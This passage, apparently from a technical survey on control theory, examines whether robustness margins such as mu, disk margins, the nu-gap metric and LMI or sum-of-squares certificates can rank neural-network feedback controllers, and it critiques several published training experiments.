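For a = 0 this is 0.83. It reaches 1 at a = 0.1 and 1.67 at a = 0.5, so whether the loop passes depends on how the engineer writes down the same controller. At a = 0.5 the smallest destabilising perturbation gives the first neuron a gain of 0.2 and the second a gain of 0.8. Both neurons receive the same input and apply the same function, so their gains cannot differ.

For a network with one hidden layer in this loop, the general formula is

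peak mu = 0.5·Σ|vᵢwᵢ| / (1 − |0.9 − 0.5·Σvᵢwᵢ|)

The denominator depends on the sum of the products, which is the slope of the network's function at zero, and the numerator depends on the sum of their absolute values. When Kretchmar divided v into equal parts, all the parts had the same sign, so neither sum changed. He attributed his result to the change being inside the LTI block and so not affecting the uncertainty. But the split into 1 + a and −a also changes only output weights inside the LTI block, and it can double mu. Mu stays the same only if the parts do not cancel one another.

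The discrepancy comes from a loose description of the neurons. Constraints that link neurons with a shared activation function remove it, because the two-neuron loop then reduces to the one-neuron loop for every a. An engineer can also merge exact duplicate neurons before running the test. Training is more likely to produce near duplicates, which can't be merged exactly, but the linking constraints still help if the biases allow them.

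Kretchmar left open what happens when the input weights change too. In the one-neuron loop, mu depends only on the product vw. A network with v = 1 and w = 1 therefore has the same mu as one with v = 0.1 and w = 10, but they compute very different functions. The second network saturates at an output of 0.1, so it can correct much less away from zero. The same function can also have different values of mu.

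### A network that does nothing scores best

For networks with w = 1, the mu formula gives 0.20 when g = 0.05 and 0.82 when g = 0.9. A network with g = 0 contributes nothing to the control signal and scores 0, the best possible value.

Suppose that the real plant drifts away from its position, which the model ignores:

x(k+1) = (1 + e)·x(k) + u(k)

The control signal is u = −0.1x − g·tanh(x). For x between −1 and 1, the gain of tanh is at least 0.76, so the state shrinks at every step as long as

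e < 0.1 + 0.76g

Without a network, the largest tolerated drift is 0.10. It is 0.14 with the g = 0.05 network and 0.79 with the g = 0.9 network. Ranking the three by mu reverses their order by tolerated drift.

The reason is that mu is relative to each network's size. For every network, the loop fails when the network's contribution, gain times g, falls to −0.1 and cancels the ordinary controller. For g = 0.05, the contribution normally lies between 0 and 0.05, and the failure point is 0.125 from the centre of that range, or five times the range's half-width. For g = 0.9, the failure point is 0.55 from the centre, which is further in absolute terms but only 1.2 times the half-width. The set of perturbations grows with g, so 1/mu refers to a different set for each network.

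The perturbation will also never occur, since tanh never has a gain of −0.1. Distance to that event indicates how easily the loop passes the test, not how much plant error the loop can absorb. A network with g = −0.05 slows the loop and halves the tolerated drift to 0.05, yet its mu is 0.33, still much better than 0.82. Kretchmar also suggested following a gradient of mu during training, but in this loop, when g is above zero, any step that lowers mu weakens the helpful network.

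Drift is only one possible error, and others favour the weaker networks:

| Number | g = 0 | g = 0.05 | g = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mu | 0 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Tolerated drift e, for x between −1 and 1 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.79 |
| Tolerated factor on the control signal, near zero | 20 | 13 | 2 |
| Tolerated extra delay in steps, near zero | 15 | 9 | 0 |
| Disk margin with σ = 0, near zero | 1.81 | 1.72 | 0.67 |
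| Certified energy gain from d to x, all states | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Certified decay rate, all states | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A strong controller tolerates drift well but overcorrects if its signal arrives late or too large. If delay is the main concern, ranking the controllers by mu happens to give the right order. The last two rows do not distinguish the networks, because tanh saturates far from zero. For the same reason, no g in the table guarantees recovery from every starting state once the drift reaches 0.1.

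Ranking the controllers by performance gives yet another order. Near zero, the loop with g = 0.9 removes almost all of the error in one step, while the loop without a network removes a tenth of it. Turchetta and colleagues use two standard controllers for linear plants to show how much the relation between performance and robustness can vary. The linear quadratic regulator, which uses the exact state, is optimal and also has good gain and phase margins. Its counterpart for noisy measurements can be optimal and still arbitrarily close to instability. They therefore treat performance and robustness as separate objectives and look for the Pareto set, the controllers for which no other controller is at least as good on both objectives and better on at least one. If the disk margin measures robustness and the speed near zero measures performance, none of the three networks beats another on both.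 A network with g = 1.5 would be outside the Pareto set, because the one with g = 0.9 is faster near zero and has a larger disk margin.

### Large margins next to a failure

A margin can also refer to real physical errors and still not cover the combination of errors that destabilizes the loop. Seiler and colleagues construct a seventh-order loop with a phase margin of 45 degrees and a gain range from 0.2 to 2.1, both large by the usual standards. But its frequency response passes close to the critical point −1, so a small simultaneous error in gain and phase makes it unstable.

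They argue that such loops were not a concern when engineers designed simple controllers by hand, because those controllers had too few free parameters to produce them. But an optimiser searching a rich class of controllers can improve the gain margin and the phase margin while making the loop less robust to simultaneous errors in gain and phase. This warning applies especially to neural networks, which have many more free parameters than hand-designed controllers.

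Perturbing one channel at a time has the same weakness in plants with several control signals, because each channel can seem robust on its own even when small errors in all of them at once would destabilise the loop. The multi-channel disk margin gives each channel its own δ, and computing it is a mu-analysis problem.

Two controllers with the same margin may also face very different model errors. Seiler and colleagues compare the measured responses of many hard disk drives with the simple model used to design their controller. The model is accurate up to a frequency of 2 to 3 in their normalised units and poor above that. A phase margin of 45 degrees may be enough for a slow controller that stays within the accurate range. A faster controller with the same margin is less safe because it operates at frequencies where the model is less accurate. If training for performance produces faster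 controllers, an engineer who compares only their margins will miss this reduction in safety.

### Jumps in real mu

Engineers usually treat masses, stiffnesses and other physical constants as real uncertain parameters. The resulting margin can change abruptly after a tiny change in the loop. Barmish, Khargonekar and colleagues (1990), in *Robustness margin need not be a continuous function of the problem data*, give an example with two real parameters, q1 and q2, both nominally zero. The margin is the largest r such that the loop is stable whenever both parameters are smaller than r in size. It is close to 0.417 for controller gains just below 3 + 2√2, or about 5.83, but drops to 0.234 at exactly that gain.

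At the critical gain, the parameter values q1 = q2 = 0.234 put two roots of the loop on the border of instability. At a slightly lower gain, the same values bring the roots very close to the border without reaching it, so they do not affect the margin. At a slightly higher gain, the loop is unstable for a narrow band of parameter values. A designer who sees only the margin of 0.417 gets what Barmish and colleagues call a "false sense of security". The jump is a property of the exact margin, not of the algorithm that computes it. A pass–fail test has the same problem, since for r = 0.3 the loop passes just below the critical gain and fails at it. Two controllers that differ by less than the tolerance of a resistor could therefore get very different results.

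The margin can also jump along the frequency axis. MathWorks' *Getting Reliable Estimates of Robustness Margins* describes a mass on a spring with a damping coefficient between 0 and 2. The system can lose stability only if the damping falls to 0, and then only at a frequency of 1 radian per second, so the margin is infinite at every other frequency. A sweep over 40 frequencies that did not include 1 radian per second returned a guaranteed margin of more than 5,000, while the true margin is 1. Adding more frequencies does not help unless one of them is exactly 1 radian per second.

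The remedy is to replace a small part of each real uncertainty with an unknown LTI block. MathWorks narrows the damping range to between 0.05 and 1.95 and adds a block with a gain of at most 0.05, which gives the peak in mu some width. The 40-point sweep now gives 2.36, and a 200-point sweep gives between 1.003 and 1.006. If this change greatly lowers a loop's margin, the original margin was very sensitive to the uncertainty model, and MathWorks recommends trusting the modified value. To interpret the method, it cites Packard and Pandey's 1993 work on the continuity of mu with real and complex blocks. *On Continuity/Discontinuity in Robustness Indicators* (1991) likewise proposes a smoothed margin for real or mixed uncertainty.

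The neurons do not cause this problem if the engineer declares their δs complex, which the mu test requires for other reasons. The problem still occurs when the same Delta also contains real plant parameters.

### When a margin does order controllers

Margins can still be useful for comparing controllers despite these examples. In the loop with drift, most of the trouble disappears if the engineer measures the margin in terms of the drift. The engineer keeps the neurons at their true gain range, from 0.76 to 1 for inputs between −1 and 1, and enlarges only e until the test fails. The resulting margins are 0.10, 0.14 and 0.79, which are in the right order for this error. Skewed mu is the version of mu-analysis that holds some blocks at a fixed size and enlarges the rest. Junnarkar and colleagues apply the same principle when they vary α by bisection and keep the neurons' sector at 0 to 1.

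The bounds must also be tight enough to separate the controllers. Controller A is better than controller B for this perturbation if A's certified value is above the value at which B fails.

The loop with the imperfect actuator illustrates this. Its unknown actuator error has gain at most b, and for a general g the loop is

x(k+1) = 0.9·x(k) − g·(p(k) + q(k))

For g = 1, the sector multiplier certified errors up to b = 0.43. For g = 1.5, an error of b = 0.27 puts the loop on the border of instability near zero, since 0.9 − 1.5 × 1.27 is about −1. The certified value is therefore enough to show that the network with g = 1 is more robust than the one with g = 1.5, even though it is less than half the true margin for g = 1. It is too low to show the same for g = 1.1, which fails at b = 0.73. The Zames–Falb multiplier raises the certified value for g = 1 to 0.9, which is enough to show that g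 = 1 is more robust than g = 1.1 as well.

Comparing two certified values without any failure values can put the controllers in the wrong order. An engineer who tested g = 1 with the sector multiplier and g = 1.1 with a better one could easily make this mistake. Even with the same multiplier for both, the gap between the certified and the true value may differ, as the two ways of writing tanh(x) showed. The trials of Turchetta and colleagues can supply failure values. If the real machine becomes unstable with a certain delay, that delay is an upper limit on its delay margin, up to the errors of a finite trial.

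A reliable ranking of controllers under one perturbation holds only for that perturbation. The network with g = 0.9 ranks ahead for drift and behind for delay, and tighter bounds would confirm both results. The engineer has to decide which errors matter, or include several of them in Delta in realistic proportions and scale them up together.

### The nu-gap metric

Instead of choosing a perturbation, an engineer can measure how far apart two plants are from the point of view of feedback. Glenn Vinnicombe introduced the nu-gap metric for this purpose in the early 1990s. For two plants with one input and one output, whose frequency responses are P1 and P2, one computes

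|P1 − P2| / √((1 + |P1|²)(1 + |P2|²))

at every frequency and takes the largest value. A further condition compares the plants' unstable poles, and if it fails, the distance is 1. Each controller has a matching margin, also between 0 and 1. It stabilises every plant whose distance from the model is smaller than this margin. An engineer can therefore compare the margin directly with the distance between the model and a plant identified from measurements.

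The metric applies to LTI loops, so it describes the network's behaviour only near zero. The distance between the model and the plant with drift e is e/√(1 + e²), or about 0.10 for e = 0.1. The margins for g = 0, 0.05 and 0.9 are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.32. Unlike under mu, the network that does nothing ranks last. The largest margin in this loop is 0.53, at g = 0.52. The strongest networks have smaller margins because they tolerate too little error in the control signal.

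These values depend on the units of u and x. If the engineer measures the control signal in a unit a tenth as large, its values become ten times larger, and the margin becomes 0.67 for g = 0 and 0.05 for g = 0.9. The order reverses because large control signals now count more in the distance. An engineer who ranks controllers by this margin must choose and justify the units, or more general frequency weights, beforehand. The disk margin of a loop with one control signal is independent of the units because it depends only on the product of plant and controller, in which they cancel.

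### Probabilistic mu

Every margin so far measures the smallest perturbation that causes a failure, however unlikely that perturbation is. Probabilistic mu-analysis instead assigns the uncertain quantities a probability distribution and bounds the probability that the loop is unstable. For the three networks, suppose the drift e is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.2. The guarantee for starting states between −1 and 1 then fails with probability 50 per cent for g = 0, 31 per cent for g = 0.05 and 0 for g = 0.9.

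Software can compute guaranteed bounds on the probability of failure by dividing the range of the uncertain quantities into boxes. A box's probability counts as safe if the upper bound on mu proves the box stable, and as failure if the software can show that every point in the box is unstable. The software splits the remaining boxes further, and the total probability of those still undecided is the gap between the two bounds. Random sampling is simpler and works with many uncertain quantities, but it gives only statistical confidence. If 1,000 random samples are all stable, an engineer can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the probability of failure is below about 0.3 per cent.

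Probabilities also change gradually where the worst-case margin jumps. In the example of Barmish and colleagues with r = 0.3, the parameter values that put the loop on the border of stability at the critical gain form a line. If q1 and q2 are uniformly distributed over their ranges, the probability of landing on that line is zero. Just above the critical gain, the line widens into a thin band and the probability of landing in it rises gradually from zero, whereas the worst-case margin drops at once from 0.417 to 0.234.

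The method depends on the assumed distribution, which engineers seldom know well. If the drift is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.1 instead of between 0 and 0.2, all three networks have a failure probability of zero, so the method no longer ranks them. It also suits constants such as a mass or a drift rate much better than neurons. A neuron's input determines its gain at every step, so drawing the gain at random would assign probabilities to loops that the trained network can never produce.

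## Experiments that select or train controllers by a margin

Kretchmar assumed that a more aggressive controller generally performs better but is closer to instability. A network that learns only from its performance will therefore tend to drift towards the stability limit. He used the stability test to stop this drift before the system became unstable, so his case studies also offer some evidence on whether mu can grade controllers.

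### Kretchmar's algorithm and case studies

The algorithm alternates between two phases. In the stability phase, learning pauses while the software looks for the largest weight changes that pass the test. It runs the test with a range for every weight in Delta, then widens or narrows the ranges depending on the result. These ranges form a box around the current weights. In the learning phase, reinforcement learning may move the weights anywhere inside the box. When a weight reaches the edge, the algorithm returns to the stability phase and computes a new box.

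The width of each box is a margin measured in units of the weights, as the one-neuron loop x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) − v·tanh(w·x(k)) shows. In this loop, V = x² decreases for all positive weights whose product is below 1.9, so learning that starts at v = w = 1 can move each weight by up to 0.37 in either direction. If it moves to v = w = 1.3, the next box allows changes of only 0.07, because the product is already 1.69. If it moves to v = 1.3 and w = 0.7 instead, the next box allows changes of 0.41.

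Each box may have its own Lyapunov function, so a proof for the whole run still needs either one function that works for all the boxes or enough time between switches from one box to another.

In the positioning task, where mu was 0.128, the squared tracking error fell by 65 per cent, from 33.20 to 11.73. In the distillation column, the final network from the constrained run, with a mu of 0.22, lowered the error by 15 per cent, from 0.286 to 0.243.

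These results support using mu as a limit on learning, but they provide very little evidence that a smaller mu means a more robust controller. The only two networks that share a plant are this last one and the unstable one with a mu of 1.2. Their mu values lie on opposite sides of 1, so a pass–fail test would have separated them just as well. The values 0.128 and 0.22 cannot be meaningfully compared because they refer to different plants and perturbations. The error figures measure performance, not robustness. A single run of the algorithm could supply better evidence, since each stability phase tests a new set of weights. An engineer could record mu for each set, then alter the simulated plant until each network fails, and check whether the networks with lower mu tolerate larger changes.

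Kretchmar also proposed a mu-gradient, the derivatives of mu with respect to the network's weights. It would show which small weight changes lower mu fastest, so learning could move towards more stable networks instead of only stopping at the edge of a box. He left this for future research.

### The derivative of a margin

The simplest way to estimate such a gradient is to change one weight slightly, run the test again and compare the results. But a network with 1,120 weights needs 1,120 extra runs for every training step. A formula avoids this. Let θ be a weight and consider the D-scaled upper bound on mu at its peak frequency:

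β = min over D of σ(DMD⁻¹)

Changing θ changes M, and the best D changes with it. At a minimum, however, a small change in D has no first-order effect on β, so the derivative can treat D as fixed. If l and r are the left and right singular vectors that belong to the largest singular value, then

dβ/dθ = real part of l\*·D·(∂M/∂θ)·D⁻¹·r

This is an example of the envelope rule, which gives the derivative of an optimal value from the optimal solution, without requiring the derivative of that solution. *Sparse Sum-of-Squares Layers for Certified Learning* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) uses the rule to train networks through sum-of-squares certificates. The network sets the coefficients of the solver's objective, and the constraints stay fixed. The derivative then follows from the solution the solver has already returned, provided that this solution is locally unique.

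In an IQC test the weights also multiply the unknowns P and Λ, so the constraints change too. The rule still works if the engineer uses both the certificate and the dual solution H, the matrix that proves no better value exists. For the largest slack t that a matrix 𝓜 allows at a fixed scale of P, with H scaled to have trace 1,

dt/dθ = −trace(H·∂𝓜/∂θ)

Both solutions must again be unique. The computation takes little time. In one of Gursoy and Mansard's training runs, on an optimisation problem with 96 binary variables, the solves took 33 seconds in total and the gradients took 5 seconds. Two existing tools took 268 and 361 seconds to compute the gradients.

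The derivative does not always exist, and sometimes it exists but is no use:

| Situation | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The peak of mu moves to another frequency | One-neuron loop at g = 1.8 | The slope of mu jumps from 0.05 to 0.95 |
| A neuron's contribution changes sign | One-neuron loop at g = 0 | The slope jumps from −5 to 5 |
| The two largest singular values are equal | M with rows (0, 4) and (1, 0) | The formula with one pair of singular vectors gives the wrong slope |
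| Real mu is discontinuous | The loop of Barmish and colleagues at the critical gain | No derivative exists |
| The margin is constant | Largest slack with P = 1, for g from 0.12 to 1.68 | The derivative is zero |

Equal singular values are common because the best D often lowers the largest singular value until it meets the next one. In the third row, scaling turns the entries 4 and 1 into 4d and 1/d, and the best choice, d = 0.5, makes both equal to 2. If the entry 4 grows slightly, the bound grows a quarter as fast. But the formula gives a slope of 0.5 with one pair of singular vectors and 0 with the other. The correct slope, 0.25, is the average of the two. In general, the weights for this average come from a dual solution.

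Even a correct derivative is only the derivative of the computed bound, which can improve while the controller behaves the same. In the loop with tanh(x) written as (1 + a)·tanh(x) − a·tanh(x), following the gradient lowers a to 0, and the loop then passes a test it had failed, with the same control signal. This could be a useful way to make a network certifiable, but it does not make the machine more robust.

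In this loop, mu depends on the sum of the absolute products |vᵢwᵢ|, so lowering mu has an effect similar to adding an L1 penalty. An L1 penalty is a standard training term that pushes small weights to exactly zero, whether or not the neurons help.

Control engineers were minimising mu long before anyone tried it with neural networks. Their standard method, D–K iteration, needs a model of the plant and alternates between finding the best controller K for a fixed D and finding the best D for that controller. In 2021, Darioush Keivan, Bin Hu and colleagues replaced the controller step with adversarial reinforcement learning, which trains the controller against a disturbance that learns to do as much damage as possible. In 2024 the group approached the problem with a direct policy search that handles the nonsmooth objective. This work is about designing robust controllers from simulated data,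 not choosing among networks that already have a certificate.

### Random input errors and the disk margin

A margin can also be used only to measure controllers after training. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear controllers on two simulated plants and then computed the controllers' disk margins from the model. They use a symmetric disk described by a number m, which means that the loop tolerates every gain factor from 1/m to m, along with certain combined errors in gain and phase. A value of 1 means no tolerance.

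Venkataraman and Seiler's first plant comes from a 1978 paper by Doyle on optimal control with noisy measurements. It has two states and grows by about 10 per cent per step without control. The optimal controller has m = 1.0007, so a gain error of less than a tenth of a per cent destabilises the loop. They then searched for a controller by reinforcement learning, starting from 30,000 random points and taking 100 gradient steps from each. The best result was nearly the same as the optimal controller and nearly as fragile, with a cost function value about 8 per cent above the optimum and m = 1.009.

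Training with more random noise acting on this plant makes the margin smaller. Noise enters the loop from outside, but an error in the plant's gain changes the loop itself, and a controller that rejects noise well can be very sensitive to that change. Venkataraman and Seiler therefore multiplied the control signal by a random factor between 1 − b and 1 + b during training. A controller that becomes unstable at a sampled factor receives a very large penalty, so the search moves away from it.

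The experiment on the first plant used values of b from 0 to 0.4 in steps of 0.1, with 20 training runs per level. The disk margin and the cost both increased with b. The second plant, a simplified flexible aircraft with a lightly damped vibration, showed the same pattern over 25 runs per level.

For a linear loop with one control signal, the disk margin is exact, so a larger value means that the modelled loop tolerates a wider range of gain and phase errors. Training varied only the gain, so the improvement extended beyond the errors used in training. This is the clearest link between a training method and robustness in these experiments, although it concerns linear controllers and exact margins, not networks and certified bounds.

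The flexible aircraft also provides the kind of case Kretchmar had in mind. Without input errors, the 25 runs produced controllers with costs between 0.0075 and 0.0085, where the optimum is 0.0072. Their disk margins ranged from 1.013, which guarantees tolerance of only a 1.3 per cent gain increase, to 1.31, which guarantees tolerance of a 31 per cent increase. An engineer who looks only at cost could easily choose a fragile controller, and computing the disk margin would prevent that.

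Venkataraman and Seiler simplified the learning by computing the expected cost and its gradient exactly from the model instead of estimating them from simulations, so training on measured data would give noisier results. The experiment also doesn't show how the controllers cope with errors outside the disk, such as a vibration at a different frequency from the one in the model.

### A certified disk margin as a constraint

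Junnarkar and colleagues train a network to maximise its reward while requiring a fixed disk margin throughout training. After each step of reinforcement learning, the software uses an LMI to check whether the new controller has the required margin. If it does not, the software replaces it with a nearby controller that does.

The replacement is the hard part because the controller's weights multiply the unknown matrices of the certificate, which makes the problem non-convex. Junnarkar and colleagues change variables so that the controller, the Lyapunov matrix and the multipliers for the neurons all enter linearly. Only the multipliers for the plant error stay fixed during this step. The software finds the nearest certified point in the new variables, then uses that point's Lyapunov matrix and multipliers to search again in the original weights. Controllers that pass the first check skip this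 computationally demanding step, and the check also updates the multipliers for the plant error.

They tested the method on a simulated cart that carries a flexible steel rod one metre long. The reward, which cannot exceed 4,000, is high when the state is close to zero and the force is small. The required disk margin of 0.353 allows gain factors from 0.70 to 1.43 if the phase is exact, and phase errors up to 20 degrees if the gain is exact.

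| Controller | Certified disk margin | Approximate reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, two layers of 19 neurons | None | 3,000 |
| Network with memory, 16 neurons | None | 3,000 |
| Network with memory, 16 neurons | 0.353 | 2,250 |
| Linear controller | 0.353 | 1,500 |

The rewards are averages over three training runs. Requiring the margin reduces the network's reward by about a quarter, but its reward is still one and a half times that of a linear controller with the same guarantee. If a regulator demands a certain margin, the relevant comparison is with that linear controller.

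The comparison does not show that the constraint made the network more robust. Junnarkar and colleagues give no margins for the two unconstrained networks, which may have met the requirement even without a certificate. They also report no tests that change the gain, add a delay or alter the rod until the controllers fail. Requiring the certificate lowered the reward, and some of that loss may be due to conservatism, because the test uses only static constraints and may reject networks that have the required margin.

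The experiment does include one kind of model error. The certificate is for a rigid rod with two states, while the networks train on a flexible rod with four. If steel's stiffness is taken as 200 GPa, the published masses and damping put the rod's resonance at about 244 radians per second, where the flexible model responds about 32 times as strongly as the rigid one. No factor in the certified disk exceeds 1.43, so the certificate does not cover the flexible rod. The loop can still be stable if the controller hardly reacts at such high frequencies, but then the evidence for stability is the simulation, as it is for the unconstrained networks.

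In a companion paper on dissipativity, Junnarkar and colleagues use the same kind of projection to enforce other guarantees, including an upper limit on the energy gain from disturbances to an output. The guarantee is again a hard constraint and the reward a soft objective. A network gets no credit for exceeding the required level, so the method never uses the margin to score networks. This avoids most of the problems with ranking, because the margin only needs to be meaningful at the required level.

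### A barrier on certificate slack

Vu and colleagues tested their barrier on certificate slack by training a network with two layers of 32 tanh neurons to imitate a model predictive controller. The controller steers a small vehicle around an indoor track at 0.15 metres per second. The experiment also varied two other parts of the training.

The training methods differ in how they measure imitation and in the data they use. Plain imitation (behaviour cloning) penalises the difference between the network's steering angle and the expert's. The exact-Q objective instead makes the expert start with the network's steering angle and plan the remaining steps as well as it can, then penalises the resulting increase in the expert's cost. With Dataset Aggregation (DAgger), the network drives the vehicle, the expert labels the situations that arise, and training continues with these examples added.

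The table lists the six networks in order of increasing slack. The hybrid objective combines plain imitation, exact-Q and the barrier. All errors are root-mean-square values measured on the vehicle.

| Training | Slack | Lateral error, cm | Heading error, rad | Change in steering per step, degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 0.0214 | 5.65 | 0.2607 | 0.61 |
| Plain imitation with DAgger | 0.0249 | 4.66 | 0.2713 | 1.06 |
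| Exact-Q | 0.0278 | 5.58 | 0.2608 | 0.81 |
| Exact-Q with DAgger | 0.0307 | 3.94 | 0.2715 | 1.40 |
| Hybrid | 0.0316 | 4.30 | 0.2680 | 7.67 |
| Hybrid with DAgger | 0.0362 | 3.88 | 0.2538 | 2.00 |

Networks with more slack mostly stay closer to the path. The rank correlation between slack and lateral accuracy is 0.89, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The other measures do not support using slack as a grade. Its correlation with heading accuracy is only 0.14, and its correlation with smooth steering is −0.89, so networks with more slack mostly steer more abruptly.

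Six networks from one family of training methods cannot show what causes these correlations. DAgger increased slack and reduced lateral error in all three pairs, which could explain much of the correlation even if slack has no effect on tracking. The experiment also does not isolate the barrier's effect, because the hybrid objective differs from exact-Q by both the barrier and the imitation term. The network trained by plain imitation also received a certificate, so certification did not require the barrier in this experiment.

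The slack values have a more serious problem. A test with the sector from 0 to 1 can pass only if the loop is stable without the network. But in the published model, a vehicle that drives parallel to the path with its steering straight never returns to the path. The largest eigenvalue of the matrix that Vu and colleagues define for this vehicle therefore cannot be negative, whatever P and Λ are.

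The reported negative values must come from a different matrix, perhaps one with narrower sector bounds or an additional stabilising controller. The certificate also assumes that the network receives the model's four states, but the network on the vehicle receives eight signals, including its own previous steering command. Until these differences are resolved, the slack values do not establish that the deployed loop is stable.

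Even with a suitable matrix, following the barrier's gradient can change the controller to make up for a poor certificate. In the one-neuron loop with g = 1 and P = Λ = 1, the slack is 0.178. Raising g to 1.11 increases the slack to 0.19, so the gradient points towards a stronger network. But lowering Λ to 0.9 gives the same 0.19 without changing the network. An optimiser that adjusts everything at once raises g and lowers Λ, so part of the change in the weights only compensates for a badly chosen Λ. Finding the best Λ before each gradient step avoids this.

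Tracking error on the normal track measures performance. A test of robustness would add weight to the vehicle, reduce its grip or delay its steering until each network failed, and then compare the order in which the networks failed with their ranking by slack. Vu and colleagues report no such test.

### Penalties and acceptance tests

A barrier needs a certified network to start from and keeps rewarding additional slack. Calafiore and El Ghaoui propose a penalty that works the other way round. They train an implicit network in simulation without a stability constraint, keeping only a limit on the weights that ensures the network's equations have a unique solution. Then they solve the certificate LMI with the weights fixed. If it fails, training resumes with the objective

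simulated cost + c·max(0, ν)

where ν is the largest eigenvalue of the certificate matrix and c is a positive constant. A positive ν measures how far the current P and Λ are from proving the result. Once ν is zero or negative, the penalty disappears, so the optimiser has no reason to inflate the slack. An engineer accepts the network only after a separate solve has confirmed the certificate, and the guarantee does not depend on how well the penalty worked.

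If the matrix came from a pure stability certificate, the optimiser could reduce the penalty without coming any closer to stability, because multiplying P and Λ by a small number also shrinks a positive ν. Calafiore and El Ghaoui's matrix also contains the cost of states and control signals, and these terms prevent this because their size is fixed.

None of their three numerical examples trains a network with the penalty, so there is no evidence yet that it improves certification or robustness. One example does allow a comparison between certified and true values. It has a scalar plant that grows by 20 per cent per step without control, and a controller with two hidden units. The certificate bounds the total discounted cost for a starting state x₀:

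| Controller | Certified cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| With connections among the hidden units | 1.3006·x₀² | 1.0744·x₀² |
| Without them | 1.3570·x₀² | 1.0789·x₀² |

The two controllers rank in the same order by certified cost as by true cost, but the improvement is about 4 per cent in certified cost and only about 0.4 per cent in true cost. The certified costs alone could not have proved the order, because the first controller's certified cost is above the second's true cost.

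The slack of the first certificate is only 0.00002 because minimizing the cost bound pushes the matrix to the edge of feasibility. A tight performance certificate therefore generally has almost no slack, even when the loop is not fragile. Here the controller multiplies the state by about −0.02 at each step, which is far from unstable.

### Sum-of-squares layers

Gursoy and Mansard optimise a certified margin directly. They train a network to stabilise a pendulum, and a sum-of-squares program computes the largest γ for which V falls at a rate of at least γ everywhere in a chosen region. The solver acts as the network's last layer, and the gradient of γ passes back through it to the weights. V cannot fall at the equilibrium, so γ can be positive only if the region excludes that point.

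Unlike raw slack, γ directly measures robustness. If the real pendulum moves differently from the model, V changes at a different rate, but it still falls as long as the difference in rate is below γ. A larger γ therefore certifies tolerance to a larger model error, measured in units that depend on V.

Gursoy and Mansard compared this method with two simpler ones. The sampled surrogate checks the decrease of V only at points on a grid during training, so it needs no solver. The post hoc method trains without a certificate and tests the result afterwards.

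| System | Training signal | Certified γ | Share of runs certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pendulum | Certified margin | 0.0274 | 100% |
| One pendulum | Sampled points | 0.0234 | 100% |
| One pendulum | No certificate | −0.7957 | 20% |
| Two coupled pendulums | Certified margin | 0.0036 | 100% |
| Two coupled pendulums | Sampled points | 0.0024 | 100% |
| Two coupled pendulums | No certificate | 0.0019 | 100% |

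Each row is an average over five runs. For one pendulum, accounting for the decrease of V in training clearly helps, and checking it at sampled points is enough for every run to receive a certificate. Training on the certified margin raises γ by a further 17 per cent. For two pendulums, even controllers trained without any certificate always pass. A brief check with three pendulums gave the same result.

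The certified margin improved, as expected when training optimises it directly. This does not show that the pendulums became more robust, because γ is only a lower bound on the tolerated error. The comparison contains no trials with a different mass, more friction or a delay to test whether the controller is more robust or merely suits the chosen V better.

The exact gradient has a larger advantage in a task outside control, where a network proposes designs for an optimisation problem and each design must raise a certified lower bound by at least 0.005. When the network was trained with the exact gradient of the certified value, all 160 evaluated designs met the requirement, including designs for problems more than three times as large as those in training. Estimating the gradient by finite differences took seven times as many solves and left 14 failures. Training on sampled points left 30,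 though it met the requirement in three of the five runs. Improving the certified value is enough in this task because that value is the goal, but in control it is a proxy for how the machine behaves when the model is wrong. An engineer can check how well the proxy works only by changing the plant.
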